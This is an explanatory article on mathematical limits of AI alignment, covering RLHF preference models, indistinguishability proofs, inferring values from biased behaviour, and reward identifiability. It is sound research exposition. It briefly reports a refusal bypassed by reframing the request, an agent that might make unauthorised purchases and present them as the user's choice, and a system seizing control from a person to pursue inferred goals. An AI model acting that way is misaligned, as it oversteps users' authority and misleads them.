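# Alignment failures that scaling may not remove: the impossibility results and their critics

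## What it means for a failure to survive scaling

AI alignment is how closely an AI system does what the people it serves intend. Some writers use the word more broadly, for agreement with human values. Much of the progress in AI has come with greater scale, meaning more training data, more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and more computation. Many kinds of error have shrunk as scale has grown. Some researchers use mathematical proofs to argue that certain alignment failures would never disappear entirely, however far scaling went. Their critics answer that the proofs concern worst cases or perfect success, and that larger models have in practice come closer to doing what people want.

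An irreducible failure is an error that stays above zero as scale grows without limit, under stated assumptions. Whether a failure is irreducible depends largely on those assumptions. For example, a failure that persists through a thousandfold increase in one kind of data may disappear with a little data of another kind.

### How a system gets its goal

A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each outcome or response. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. Developers can train a policy to score highly on a given reward function, but nobody knows how to write down a reward function for "a helpful and honest answer". Instead, developers usually learn one from people's judgements, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

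*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) formally describes RLHF in three steps. First, people compare samples of a model's output. Developers then train a reward model to predict which response people prefer. Finally, they adjust the original model, called the policy, so that its responses score well on the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its starting version.

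The second step needs an assumption about how choices relate to scores. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring response a to response b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

A response with score 2 beats one with score 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training starts from the recorded choices and looks for the scores that make them most probable.

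Casper and colleagues give a small example in which this method works as designed but gives the wrong result. Type A actions are worth 1 to an evaluator, who always recognises their value. Type B actions are worth 10, but the evaluator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise values them at 0. B averages 4 against A's 1, even counting only the value the evaluator notices. But A wins 60% of head-to-head comparisons, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a score advantage for A of about 0.41.

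Optimisation then makes matters worse. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that when training pushes hard towards high scores, a small gap in scores can move a large amount of probability. Under the standard RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of choosing A over B by exp(β × gap), where β measures the strength of the push. With β = 10, a model that starts out choosing A 50% of the time ends up choosing it about 98% of the time.

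### Errors that shrink and errors that stay

Learning theory has a standard way to divide up the error of a trained network. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, review it. Approximation error arises because the chosen family of networks may be too limited to represent the best predictor. Statistical error arises because a finite sample only roughly reflects the population it came from, and optimisation error is what remains when training stops short of the best fit to that sample. A trained network's expected loss exceeds the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve by at most

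approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimisation error.

Larger networks, more data and more computation respectively attack these three terms. (The full guarantees in the review, which control all three at once, hold for a special design of parallel subnetworks, so the sum is a guide to large language models and no proof about them.)

All three terms measure distance from the best predictor of the training signal, which in the example of A and B is the evaluator's choices. A million more comparisons, an enormous reward model and flawless training would drive all three terms towards zero. The reward model would then predict very accurately that A wins 60% of the time, and it would still rank A first. The shortfall people care about therefore has two parts: the distance from the trained model to the best predictor of the signal, and the distance from that predictor to what people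 intended. Scaling reduces the first. Whether anything in the signal can close the second depends on how the signal is produced, which is the subject of most of the theorems in this debate.

This second part is different from the "irreducible loss" in research on scaling. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) splits a model's prediction loss into a reducible part, which falls smoothly as computation increases, and a constant that estimates the entropy of the data, meaning how unpredictable the text or images are. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates a floor of about 0.593 bits per byte of text, against 0.638 for the best public model in its comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base. The loss remaining at that floor would not be a mistake or a sign of misalignment, just as a forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads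 is not making an error that could be corrected.

The floor also depends on the information available. The 0.593 figure applies to contexts of 512 bytes, and a longer context could lower it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve, or I(X;Y)/H(Y). No model of any size exceeds this ceiling. The gap between the ceiling and 100% has two parts: one that extra context would close, such as a missing document or a user's unstated preference, and a subjective one where no determinate answer exists. "More data" can therefore mean more examples of the same kind or information of a new kind. If an evaluator can't see what B is worth, yet another comparison of A with B adds nothing, but a tool that let the evaluator see B's worth would fix the problem.

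Scaling can remove some consistent errors. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides error into bias, where a system keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance, where it chooses inconsistently. The preference for A over B is a bias that scaling doesn't remove, but a bigger network can remove the biased errors that come from a network being too small for its task.

### Two worlds, one set of data

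Many of the impossibility proofs share a pattern that an example with two options, A and B, can illustrate. In one world, evaluators see everything and A is slightly better than B, but a little noise in their choices means that they pick A 60% of the time. In a second world, B is far better, but evaluators overlook its value in 60% of cases, so they again pick A 60% of the time. The comparisons follow the same distribution in both worlds, even though the right choice is A in the first and B in the second.

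Now take any learner, and let p be the probability that it settles on A after seeing the comparisons. Since the data look the same in both worlds, p is the same too. The learner errs with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds it errs at least half the time. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of comparisons.

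Three things can defeat such a proof in practice. The learner may get evidence that differs between the worlds. A third action may be acceptable in both. Or one world may be much more common than the other. If the first world holds 99% of the time, a learner that always picks A is wrong only 1% of the time, although it is always wrong in the second world.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, describe a case from ordinary use. They asked Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they wrote instead that they suspected a coworker of planning this against them and wanted to be prepared, it listed the strategies. A bully can send the second message as easily as a victim can, so the words alone do not determine the right response. The model could get new evidence by asking a follow-up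 question that a real victim would answer easily. Or it could limit itself to advice such as "keep brief notes", which serves a victim better than a bully but may help the victim less than a full answer would.

### What the different theorems prove

When the data in the two worlds differ slightly, the same reasoning gives a lower bound, a proof that any method must have at least a stated error or use at least a stated amount of resources. Suppose that people choose one answer over another 51% of the time in one world and 49% in the other. A learner needs roughly 6,800 independent comparisons to identify the majority's choice correctly 95% of the time, whichever world it is in. With 100 comparisons, it can do little better than guess. This limit applies to any learner with a fixed amount of data, and it weakens as the amount of data grows.

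Other theorems involve no learning and show that a list of demands contradicts itself, as Arrow's theorem does for methods of combining many people's rankings. Mattsson and colleagues prove one about an AI that advises a defender and an attacker whose interests are directly opposed. The AI cannot tell them apart, so the first demand is that both receive the same advice. The second is that the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, and the third is that in at least one game it leaves the attacker unable to work out his. In the games they study, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a system of linear equations, which is comparatively easy, so advice that fully helps her also fully helps him. Any two of the demands can hold together, provided the attacker could not solve every game unaided, and Mattsson and colleagues ask which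 one to relax. Vetting users gives up the assumption that the AI cannot tell them apart. Deliberately imperfect advice gives up full helpfulness, and commercial pressure works against that.

The last group concerns checking a system rather than building it. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every instance. It is computationally hard if every known method takes impractically long on some instances, or if every possible method does under some conjecture. Rice's theorem is the usual source of undecidability results about the behaviour of programs. Such results depend on requiring a correct answer in every case, as the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) illustrates.

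| Kind of theorem | Which cases it covers | Exact or approximate success | Effect of more scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishability | Every learner fails in at least one of the matching worlds, though it may succeed in the others | Rules out exact identification; rules out approximate success only where no action is nearly right in all the worlds | None from more data of the same kind |
| Inconsistent requirements | Every procedure breaks some requirement in some case | Usually exact; a slightly weaker requirement may be achievable | None while the requirements stand |
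| Lower bound for a limited budget | Every learner with that budget, in the least favourable world | Approximate: the bound gives the size of the error | A larger budget lowers the bound |
| Undecidability | Every checking program fails on some system | Exact: a correct yes or no each time | None for the general problem |
| Computational hardness | Every fast method fails on some instances, often under a conjecture | Usually exact, though some results cover approximation | Helps on small or easy instances |

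### Who has made the claim, and how strongly

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2018) is an early statement of the argument and uses "values" in the broad sense. Eckersley accepted that the conditions of Arrow's theorem might not apply to an AI and relied instead on theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people with better or worse lives. These theorems show that no single ranking of outcomes can satisfy certain sets of plausible ethical requirements, and they apply equally to a ranking learned from people.

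Eckersley advised giving machines uncertain objectives, such as a probability distribution over several rankings, but this does not remove the conflict. If n requirements cannot all hold, every ranking breaks at least one of them, so the probabilities of breaking each requirement add up to at least 1, and some requirement must fail with probability 1/n or more. With two requirements this gives one half, by the same addition as in the two worlds. The paper makes a strong claim about single, complete objectives and a much weaker one about whether machines can behave acceptably.

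In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) sorted dozens of results into five categories: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. Deduction covers undecidability and related results, trade-offs cover inconsistent requirements, and intractability covers computational hardness. Induction concerns choosing one of the many models that fit a finite set of experiences. The best-known results in this category are the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged evenly over every conceivable problem. Real problems have structure, and Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that this gives some algorithms an advantage.

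Their survey's claims are more qualified than its title suggests. They mark Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it, as unproven. They accept a proof that AI is uncontrollable, but only "under degenerate conditions", and add that the same proof would rule out a person's control over themselves. They conclude that nobody can have a 100% guarantee of safety but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable".

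Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into 13 tractable ones and 10 fundamental ones, which can't be fully solved without a method that is no longer RLHF. "Fundamental" therefore doesn't mean "immune to scale". They call the distinction "soft" and several of their own classifications marginal. Some of the ten involve an irreducible failure, such as the fact that different reward models can fit the feedback equally well even with infinite data. But the ten also include the trade-off between the cost and the quality of feedback, where a bigger budget plainly helps. They classify the vulnerability of policies to deliberate attack as tractable, although they concede that no one has yet achieved certified protection against realistic attacks.

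Großmann (2026) makes the boldest recent version of the claim in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He, too, uses "alignment" to mean alignment with human intentions and values broadly, and by "not solvable" he means that no general guarantee covers open-ended use. He grants that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions and that the hardness results he cites are worst-case. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, still lists "Is robust alignment mathematically achievable?" among the field's fundamental problems.

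Großmann responds to the objection that approximate alignment may be good enough by arguing that rare failures add up. A system that fails once per million uses and is used a hundred million times a day fails a hundred times a day, and failures that copy themselves or spread between systems could do more damage than that count suggests. This is a good reason to want very low failure rates, but it doesn't establish a limit on how low they can go. Only a lower bound or an indistinguishability result for the system in question could do that.

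## Inferring values from the behaviour of imperfect people

In the example of options A and B, the reward model learned the wrong ranking because evaluators often overlooked what B was worth. To correct for such mistakes, a learner would need to know both what people want and where they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to make this correction, however much of it a learner observes.

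Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's reward function from what they do. The usual methods assume that people choose optimally, apart from some random noise. But people make systematic mistakes, such as overrating their own judgement and underestimating how long a project will take. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could infer about a person's reward function without assuming anything about how rational the person is.

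### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π, and a pair fits the person if p(R) = π.

The observer in this model knows the person's policy π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so it would learn nothing from further observation. Even so, for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

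Suppose that a person always takes cake over salad. At least three pairs fit.

| Reading of the person | Reward for cake, salad | Planner | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1, 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Cake |
| Anti-rational cake-hater | −1, 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Salad |
| Creature of habit | 0, 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Either |

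The cake-hater reading is implausible, but a fourth reading is ordinary. The person would rather eat salad but gives in whenever there is cake on the table. To help this person well, a helper needs to know whether the first or the fourth reading is true, but both predict the same choices.

Asking the person what they want doesn't avoid the theorem, because speech is behaviour too. If the person says "I wish I'd had the salad", the remark is part of π, and a planner that produces cake-eating from habit can also produce such remarks from habit. The remark is evidence of what the person wants only if the observer already assumes that people mostly mean what they say about their wishes.

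In terms of probability, an observer who wants to know how well a reward function R explains the behaviour has to calculate

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. Without P(p), a prior judgement of how likely each planner is, the calculation can't start. The Bradley–Terry model supplies one by putting all the weight on a single kind of planner, which picks the better option more often the bigger the gap in scores. Some ambiguity about rewards remains even when the planner is known, but watching the person in more environments can reduce it. It can't necessarily reduce the ambiguity between planner and reward.

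### What ignorance of the planner can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann take their estimate of the damage from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong. The measure is regret, the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one.

The earlier argument about two worlds with the same data also applies here, with lost value in place of errors. For example, a helper might serve either cake or salad each day for ten days. In one world cake is worth 1 and salad 0, and in the other the values are swapped. Serving cake on seven days loses 3 in the first world and 7 in the second. The two losses always add up to 10, so the helper can't guarantee a loss of less than 5.

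The general proof follows the same steps. Let M be the highest total reward any policy could earn in some world, m the lowest, and G what the agent earns. Its regret there is M − G. In the mirror world every reward r becomes 1 − r, which turns the worst policy into the best one, and the agent's regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible in either world, so in at least one of them the agent's regret is at least half of that. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to people by treating behaviour as a corrupted signal of what the person's best behaviour would have been. Whatever an AI does after its observations, some reward function fits those observations and gives its policy at least half the largest possible regret.

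The bound depends on treating every conceivable reward function as possible. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because allowing every kind of corruption leaves no connection between the signal and the truth. A helper who could put both dishes on the table would lose nothing in either of the two worlds above. The theorem still covers this helper, but only because the full set of reward functions includes one for a person who dislikes being offered both. The bound shows how much a helper could lose if it knew nothing about the planner, but it doesn't estimate how often a real helper would go wrong.

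### Why simplicity doesn't break the tie

Learning theorists usually get around results of this kind, the "no free lunch" theorems, by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't rule out the anti-rational cake-hater, even though that theory looks contrived.

Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A very short program can output a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about a million bits long. A learner can turn this measure into a prior by halving an explanation's starting weight for every extra bit in its shortest program.

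Now take any pair that fits the person. A program can recover π from it just by applying the planner to the reward function, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. In the other direction, a few extra instructions turn a program for π into any of three "degenerate" pairs:

- a planner that ignores its input and returns π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π would do and 0 for anything else
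- the same pair with both parts negated, so that the planner seeks the lowest reward and doing what π would do earns −1.

These are the habitual cake-eater, the cake-lover and the cake-hater. Each is within a small constant of the shortest explanation of any kind.

A second proposition states that whichever pair of planner and reward is the right one, its exact opposite also fits the behaviour and is about as simple. If −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, then −p applied to −R gives π again. For example, the behaviour of a parent who loves their children and looks after them fairly well also fits a parent who wishes them harm and consistently fails to cause it.

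Even a difference of a few bits in simplicity can matter. If the sign changes took 20 extra bits, the prior would favour the loving parent by about a million to one. But a search for the highest reward and a search for the lowest are about equally long in most programming languages, so the gap may be close to zero, or may even favour the mirror image. Evidence soon outweighs such gaps in most uses of Occam's razor. Here the two explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, so no amount of data can change the odds set by the choice of language.

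The choice of language also leaves a loophole in the theorem, because one could invent a language in which the right pair is written as the single symbol "0" and all competing pairs have extremely long descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as applying a planner or changing a sign have short descriptions.

Other definitions of simplicity do no better. Counting running time as well as length barely penalises the habit pair, which runs about as fast as π itself. It doesn't rule out the other two pairs either if planners can read the reward function's code. Requiring a simple planner, or a simple reward function, fails because each degenerate pair has one or the other. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow hybrids, such as a person who acts from habit in some situations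 and greedily in the rest.

### Is the sensible reading really longer?

These propositions establish a near-tie. To conclude that simplicity would mislead an observer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgements about what counts as a mistake, to be clearly longer than the degenerate ones. They argue for this claim, their Conjecture 9, but don't prove it, and they note that a formal definition of "sensible" would probably already solve the problem.

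They offer three arguments. First, human irrationality is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to get such details right for every bias. Second, the pair also has to settle questions that π leaves open and on which people differ. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about the rational choice in well-known puzzles about gambling. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one.

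None of these is decisive. The sensible pair may be very complex, but so is human behaviour, and only the difference in their complexity matters. The shortest way to generate a person's behaviour may be to write down what the person wants and how they go about getting it. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair plus some extra code, making them slightly longer. This is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove. If the extra code came to 30 bits, the prior would favour the sensible pair by about a billion to one.

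The best reason to doubt this possibility comes from a detail of their second argument. A sensible pair determines both the policy and how far each choice falls short of the best one. In the degenerate pairs, this shortfall is zero or constant everywhere. If the shortfalls are complicated and π doesn't determine them in any simple way, the sensible pair needs extra bits to specify them. The reply is that this condition is the point in dispute. If the shortest program for π already computes a goal and a set of biases, specifying the shortfalls takes few extra bits. Nobody has found a simple way to extract them from behaviour, which is limited evidence for the conjecture.

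Another worry is that the argument, if it worked, would also seem to show that Occam's razor can't find the laws of physics. Physicists also explain the history of the universe with a pair, laws and initial conditions. That pair has degenerate rivals, such as empty initial conditions plus the single law "this exact history happens". That law can use the shortest description of the history, so the rival is nearly as short as the true pair. The true laws are complicated too, and physicists haven't finished finding them.

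Part of the answer is that a degenerate theory that predicts every event correctly does no harm to someone who only wants predictions, whereas a helper has to separate the reward function R from the planner and pursue R better than the person does. Physicists sometimes need to separate laws from starting conditions too, to work out what would have happened if things had started differently, but they can start experiments in many different ways and watch the same laws act on each. Nobody can watch one person's planner act on a second reward function. Economists come close when they pay people to choose a particular option, but they have to assume that the money changes what people want but not how they choose.

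The theorem about planners, the regret bound and the near-tie all stand. Conjecture 9 is still open, and the proofs don't establish the title's claim that Occam's razor is insufficient. That claim is probably true, but for a somewhat different reason. The shortest program for a person's behaviour would most likely describe a brain and how it learns, with many parts, none of them labelled "goal" or "error". Someone would still have to decide which parts a helper should serve and which it should compensate for.

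### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call such a decision a normative assumption, meaning a premise about the reward function or the planner that observation alone can't supply. They see it as a case of the philosopher David Hume's point that no description of what is the case settles what ought to be. People do manage to infer one another's wishes, and their conclusions often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they must share assumptions that go beyond both the evidence and a preference for simplicity.

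It is unclear how much must be assumed. Two bits are enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs by name, but near-copies would take their place. A list that also excluded all the near-copies might amount to describing the right pair by hand.

Most attempts so far assume a particular form for the planner. Earlier researchers whom Armstrong and Mindermann discuss allowed the planner to be short-sighted or to discount the future inconsistently, then inferred the person's preferences and biases together. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on the idea that people have limited attention and so plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings. With a model like this, researchers can explain an odd choice by something the person failed to notice rather than by a strange preference. If the assumed form is wrong, however, the method can produce a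 wrong answer with high confidence.

Another approach is to examine the internal process by which a person makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that she will. Her action fits both goals, though they are opposites. Someone who could read her decision procedure might see whether it computes odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. The theorem covers only inference from behaviour, so it doesn't rule this out. But the approach requires knowing what the symbols in Alice's head stand for, which is hard to establish even for a program with descriptive variable names.

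A system can intervene as well as observe. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose the user notices every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. Options that succeed 80% and 40% of the time will then seem to succeed 90% and 70% of the time. The user behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose options really succeed at those higher rates, so the observer cannot tell the two apart, however many choices it sees.

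Biechy and colleagues then let the observer make an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user stops choosing it, but a user with confirmation bias, who discounts bad news about an option they already trust, keeps choosing it. With a long enough run of failures, the observer can tell the two apart as reliably as they like. The test works only for biases that depend on what the user already believes. It can't detect a user who misses some successes, for example, because that user sees forced failures the same way anyone else does.

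This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows how the person would react to a run of forced failures. The test succeeds because it considers only two kinds of user, both of whom want successes. A third kind, who enjoyed failing, would also carry on, so the observer would wrongly conclude that this user was biased.

### Human writing as a source of assumptions

Unlike earlier methods, language models can learn from written remarks about what people wanted and where they went wrong, which are common in diet books, apologies, court judgments and letters to advice columnists. Whether most people would call a given choice a mistake is an ordinary prediction problem, and larger models trained on more text may well get better at it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it does apply to the further step of treating those judgements as a guide to what the person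 really wants. No amount of text can justify that step without some assumption.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the idea into practice in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They multiply the difference in scores in the Bradley–Terry formula by a factor β, which represents how reliable a choice is. Developers normally use one value of β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues had a language model judge how likely each choice was to reflect a cognitive bias, and they lowered β where bias seemed likely.

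They tested this on thousands of questions about 29 biases, with simulated evaluators who favoured the biased answer over the correct one three times out of four. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer 42% of the time before this training, less than 2% after ordinary training with a fixed β, and 68% after training with the variable β. Accuracy fell with the fixed β because, when biased choices outnumber correct ones by three to one, the formula ranks the biased answer first for any fixed value of β. The correct answer ranks first only if β is more than three times as high for the correct choices as for the biased ones.

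The method is limited by how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 biases the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the method improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. In the main experiment, where the judge was a small model, Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge's scores consistently pointed the wrong way, and reversed those scores. This correction is a small version of the choice between (p, R) and (−p, −R), and a few human labels were enough to make that choice. A stronger judge, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, did not require this correction on a smaller set of questions about eight familiar biases, where it identified the biased answer 98% of the time.

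These were textbook biases with agreed right answers, and the evaluators were simulated. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that the method could become paternalistic outside such cases, because a language model would be overruling people's stated preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more extreme form of the problem. A system that had correctly inferred an irrational person's goals, and aimed only to achieve them, could achieve them more fully by taking control away from that person.

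Language models seem to have learned how people interpret one another, including the mistakes people make. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to rank 47 choices between sets of items by how strongly each choice revealed a liking for a particular item. The ranking by GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. But when GPT-4o predicted which of two gambles people would take, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the higher average payoff and only 0.48 with people's real choices. Psychologists have found that people also expect others to be more rational than those others really are. An assistant that makes this assumption might see a customer take a bad bet and conclude that the customer likes risk.

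None of the 47 choices was designed to contain a mistake, so the high correlation shows that a model can share human assumptions in easy cases, but not whether it can find the goal behind a biased choice. There are signs that models struggle even with easier tasks. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024), a language model tried to learn from simulated people's choices how averse they were to risk and to disappointment. It reliably learned some combinations of the two and persistently failed on others. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro watched demonstrations of household tasks that followed unstated preferences, such as washing fruit before cutting it. It correctly named 63% of the simpler preferences and 52% of those about the order of steps. Newer models may do better on both tests, since neither involves a proven limit.

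Even a perfect reader of human writing would find that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In the research on gambling puzzles that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, some participants changed their minds about the rational choice after hearing an argument for the other side. A careful assistant would notice that the evidence doesn't settle what such people want, and would ask them. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), frontier models systematically fail to tell whether a user's stated preferences determine an action. An agent built on such a model might buy something the user never authorised and present the purchase as the user's choice.

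## Reward functions that no amount of data can tell apart

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an observer who knows nothing about how people turn goals into choices. Even if the observer knows this exactly, including how often people make mistakes, several reward functions may still fit everything the observer sees. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity remains for the most common kinds of data, and when it does harm.

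### When ambiguity matters

One framework treats a source of data as a function f. If the true reward function is R, a learner with unlimited data sees f(R), which might be the complete policy of someone who pursues R. Two reward functions belong to the same class if f gives the same data for both. The learner can find the class that contains R but can't tell which function in that class is R.

How much this matters depends on what the reward function is for. Let g(R) be whatever someone wants to compute from it, such as the best policy in a particular environment. The ambiguity is harmless exactly when, for every pair of reward functions,

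f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Every reward function in a class must give the same result. For example, a perfectly rational commuter who always takes the tram reveals that the tram is best, but not whether the bus or a taxi comes second. An assistant that books the tram every day doesn't need that ranking until the trams stop running.

A bigger model can't extract information that the data lack, as in the earlier example of two worlds with the same data. A learner can use a rule to choose among the reward functions that fit the data equally well. However clever the rule, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the learner gets g right for every possible true reward function only if the ambiguity was already harmless. The rule may still work well if it favours the reward functions that people usually have.

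### A reward function with a hidden loan

In tasks with many steps, an agent usually gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward of 1 that arrives t steps from now counts as γᵗ. Potential shaping is a way to alter a reward function without altering the behaviour it produces. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

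where s′ is the state that follows action a. Along any path, the amount added for entering a state cancels the amount subtracted at the next step. On an endless path only −Φ of the starting state is left over, and no later choice can change that.

Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and an agent can stay or move at every step. R is 1 for staying in A and 0 for everything else. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

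| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −1 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −10 |

R′ modifies R in the way a loan would. Moving to B adds 9 to the reward immediately, each further step there subtracts 1 as interest, and leaving subtracts 10. At γ = 0.9, paying 1 at every step forever, starting with the next step, has a present value of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, which exactly cancels the initial gain. Under either reward function, an agent in A values staying there forever at 10 and moving to B forever at 0.

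R and R′ produce the same behavior even in noisy agents. In a common model of such agents, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its long-run value), so a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, the agent stays in A 87% of the time and leaves B 71% of the time, whether it is pursuing R or R′.

Suppose a developer learns R′ from observing someone whose real reward function is R, then uses R′ in a system with γ = 0.5. For the system, staying in A is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, while moving to B and remaining there is worth 9 − 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 8. The reward for moving to B and the later penalties for staying there cancel out only at the original discount factor, so the system goes to B and stays, which earns nothing under the person's real reward function.

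A smaller change in the discount factor can have the same effect if the loan is bigger. With Φ(B) = X and a new factor γ′, moving to B permanently is worth X(0.9 − γ′)/(1 − γ′), compared with 1/(1 − γ′) for staying in A. The system therefore leaves A whenever X(0.9 − γ′) exceeds 1. At γ′ = 0.89, any X above 100 is enough. Skalse and Abate prove a general version for any environment where actions affect what happens. For every true reward function and every change in the discount factor, however small, some other reward function fits the data perfectly and ranks policies very differently after the change.

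Changing how the world responds to actions causes a similar problem. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that steps right is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Suppose one reward function gives 3 for landing directly to the right and 0 for landing on either diagonal, while another gives −3 for landing directly to the right and 3 for either diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for stepping right, so they produce the same behaviour on this floor. On a dry floor, where the agent always lands directly to the right, the first gives 3 for stepping right and the second gives −3. This ambiguity disappears if rewards can depend only on the state and the action, and not on where the agent lands, but potential shaping remains possible.

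### Demonstrations and comparisons

A learner can ask people which of two paths is better instead of watching what they do. Skalse and colleagues show that this can reveal more about the reward function, depending on what people compare.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| A perfectly rational person's policy | Everything except which actions are best | Yes |
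| A Boltzmann-rational person's policy | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of short clips | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of short clips | At least the unit of measurement, and in some environments the size of the gaps | Not always |

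Each endless path that starts in A has the same total reward under R and R′, so comparing such paths can't tell the two apart, but comparing one-step clips can. Suppose a rater compares staying in A with moving to B. Under R, staying scores 1 higher, so the rater prefers it about 73% of the time. Under R′, moving scores 8 higher, so the rater almost always prefers moving.

This result depends on raters judging a clip only by the rewards inside it. A thoughtful rater might also consider where the clip leaves the agent. If the rater adds the discounted value of the best continuation, staying in A is worth 10 and moving to B is worth 8.1 under both R and R′, so R and R′ are again impossible to tell apart. The advantage of clips therefore depends on how raters judge them, which the comparisons themselves may not reveal.

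The last row of the table implies that a rater who never errs can be less informative than one who does. Suppose that three outcomes are worth 0, 4 and 10 in one world, and 0, 6 and 10 in another. A perfect rater ranks them identically in both. But a system that must choose between the middle outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst, worth 5 on average, should gamble only in the first world. If raters make more mistakes when two values are close, the frequency of their mistakes reveals the size of the gaps. As Skalse and colleagues point out, this information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise in their judgments. If raters make mistakes for other reasons, such as tiredness or poor eyesight, the learner will get the gaps wrong.

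### Scores that shift with the prompt

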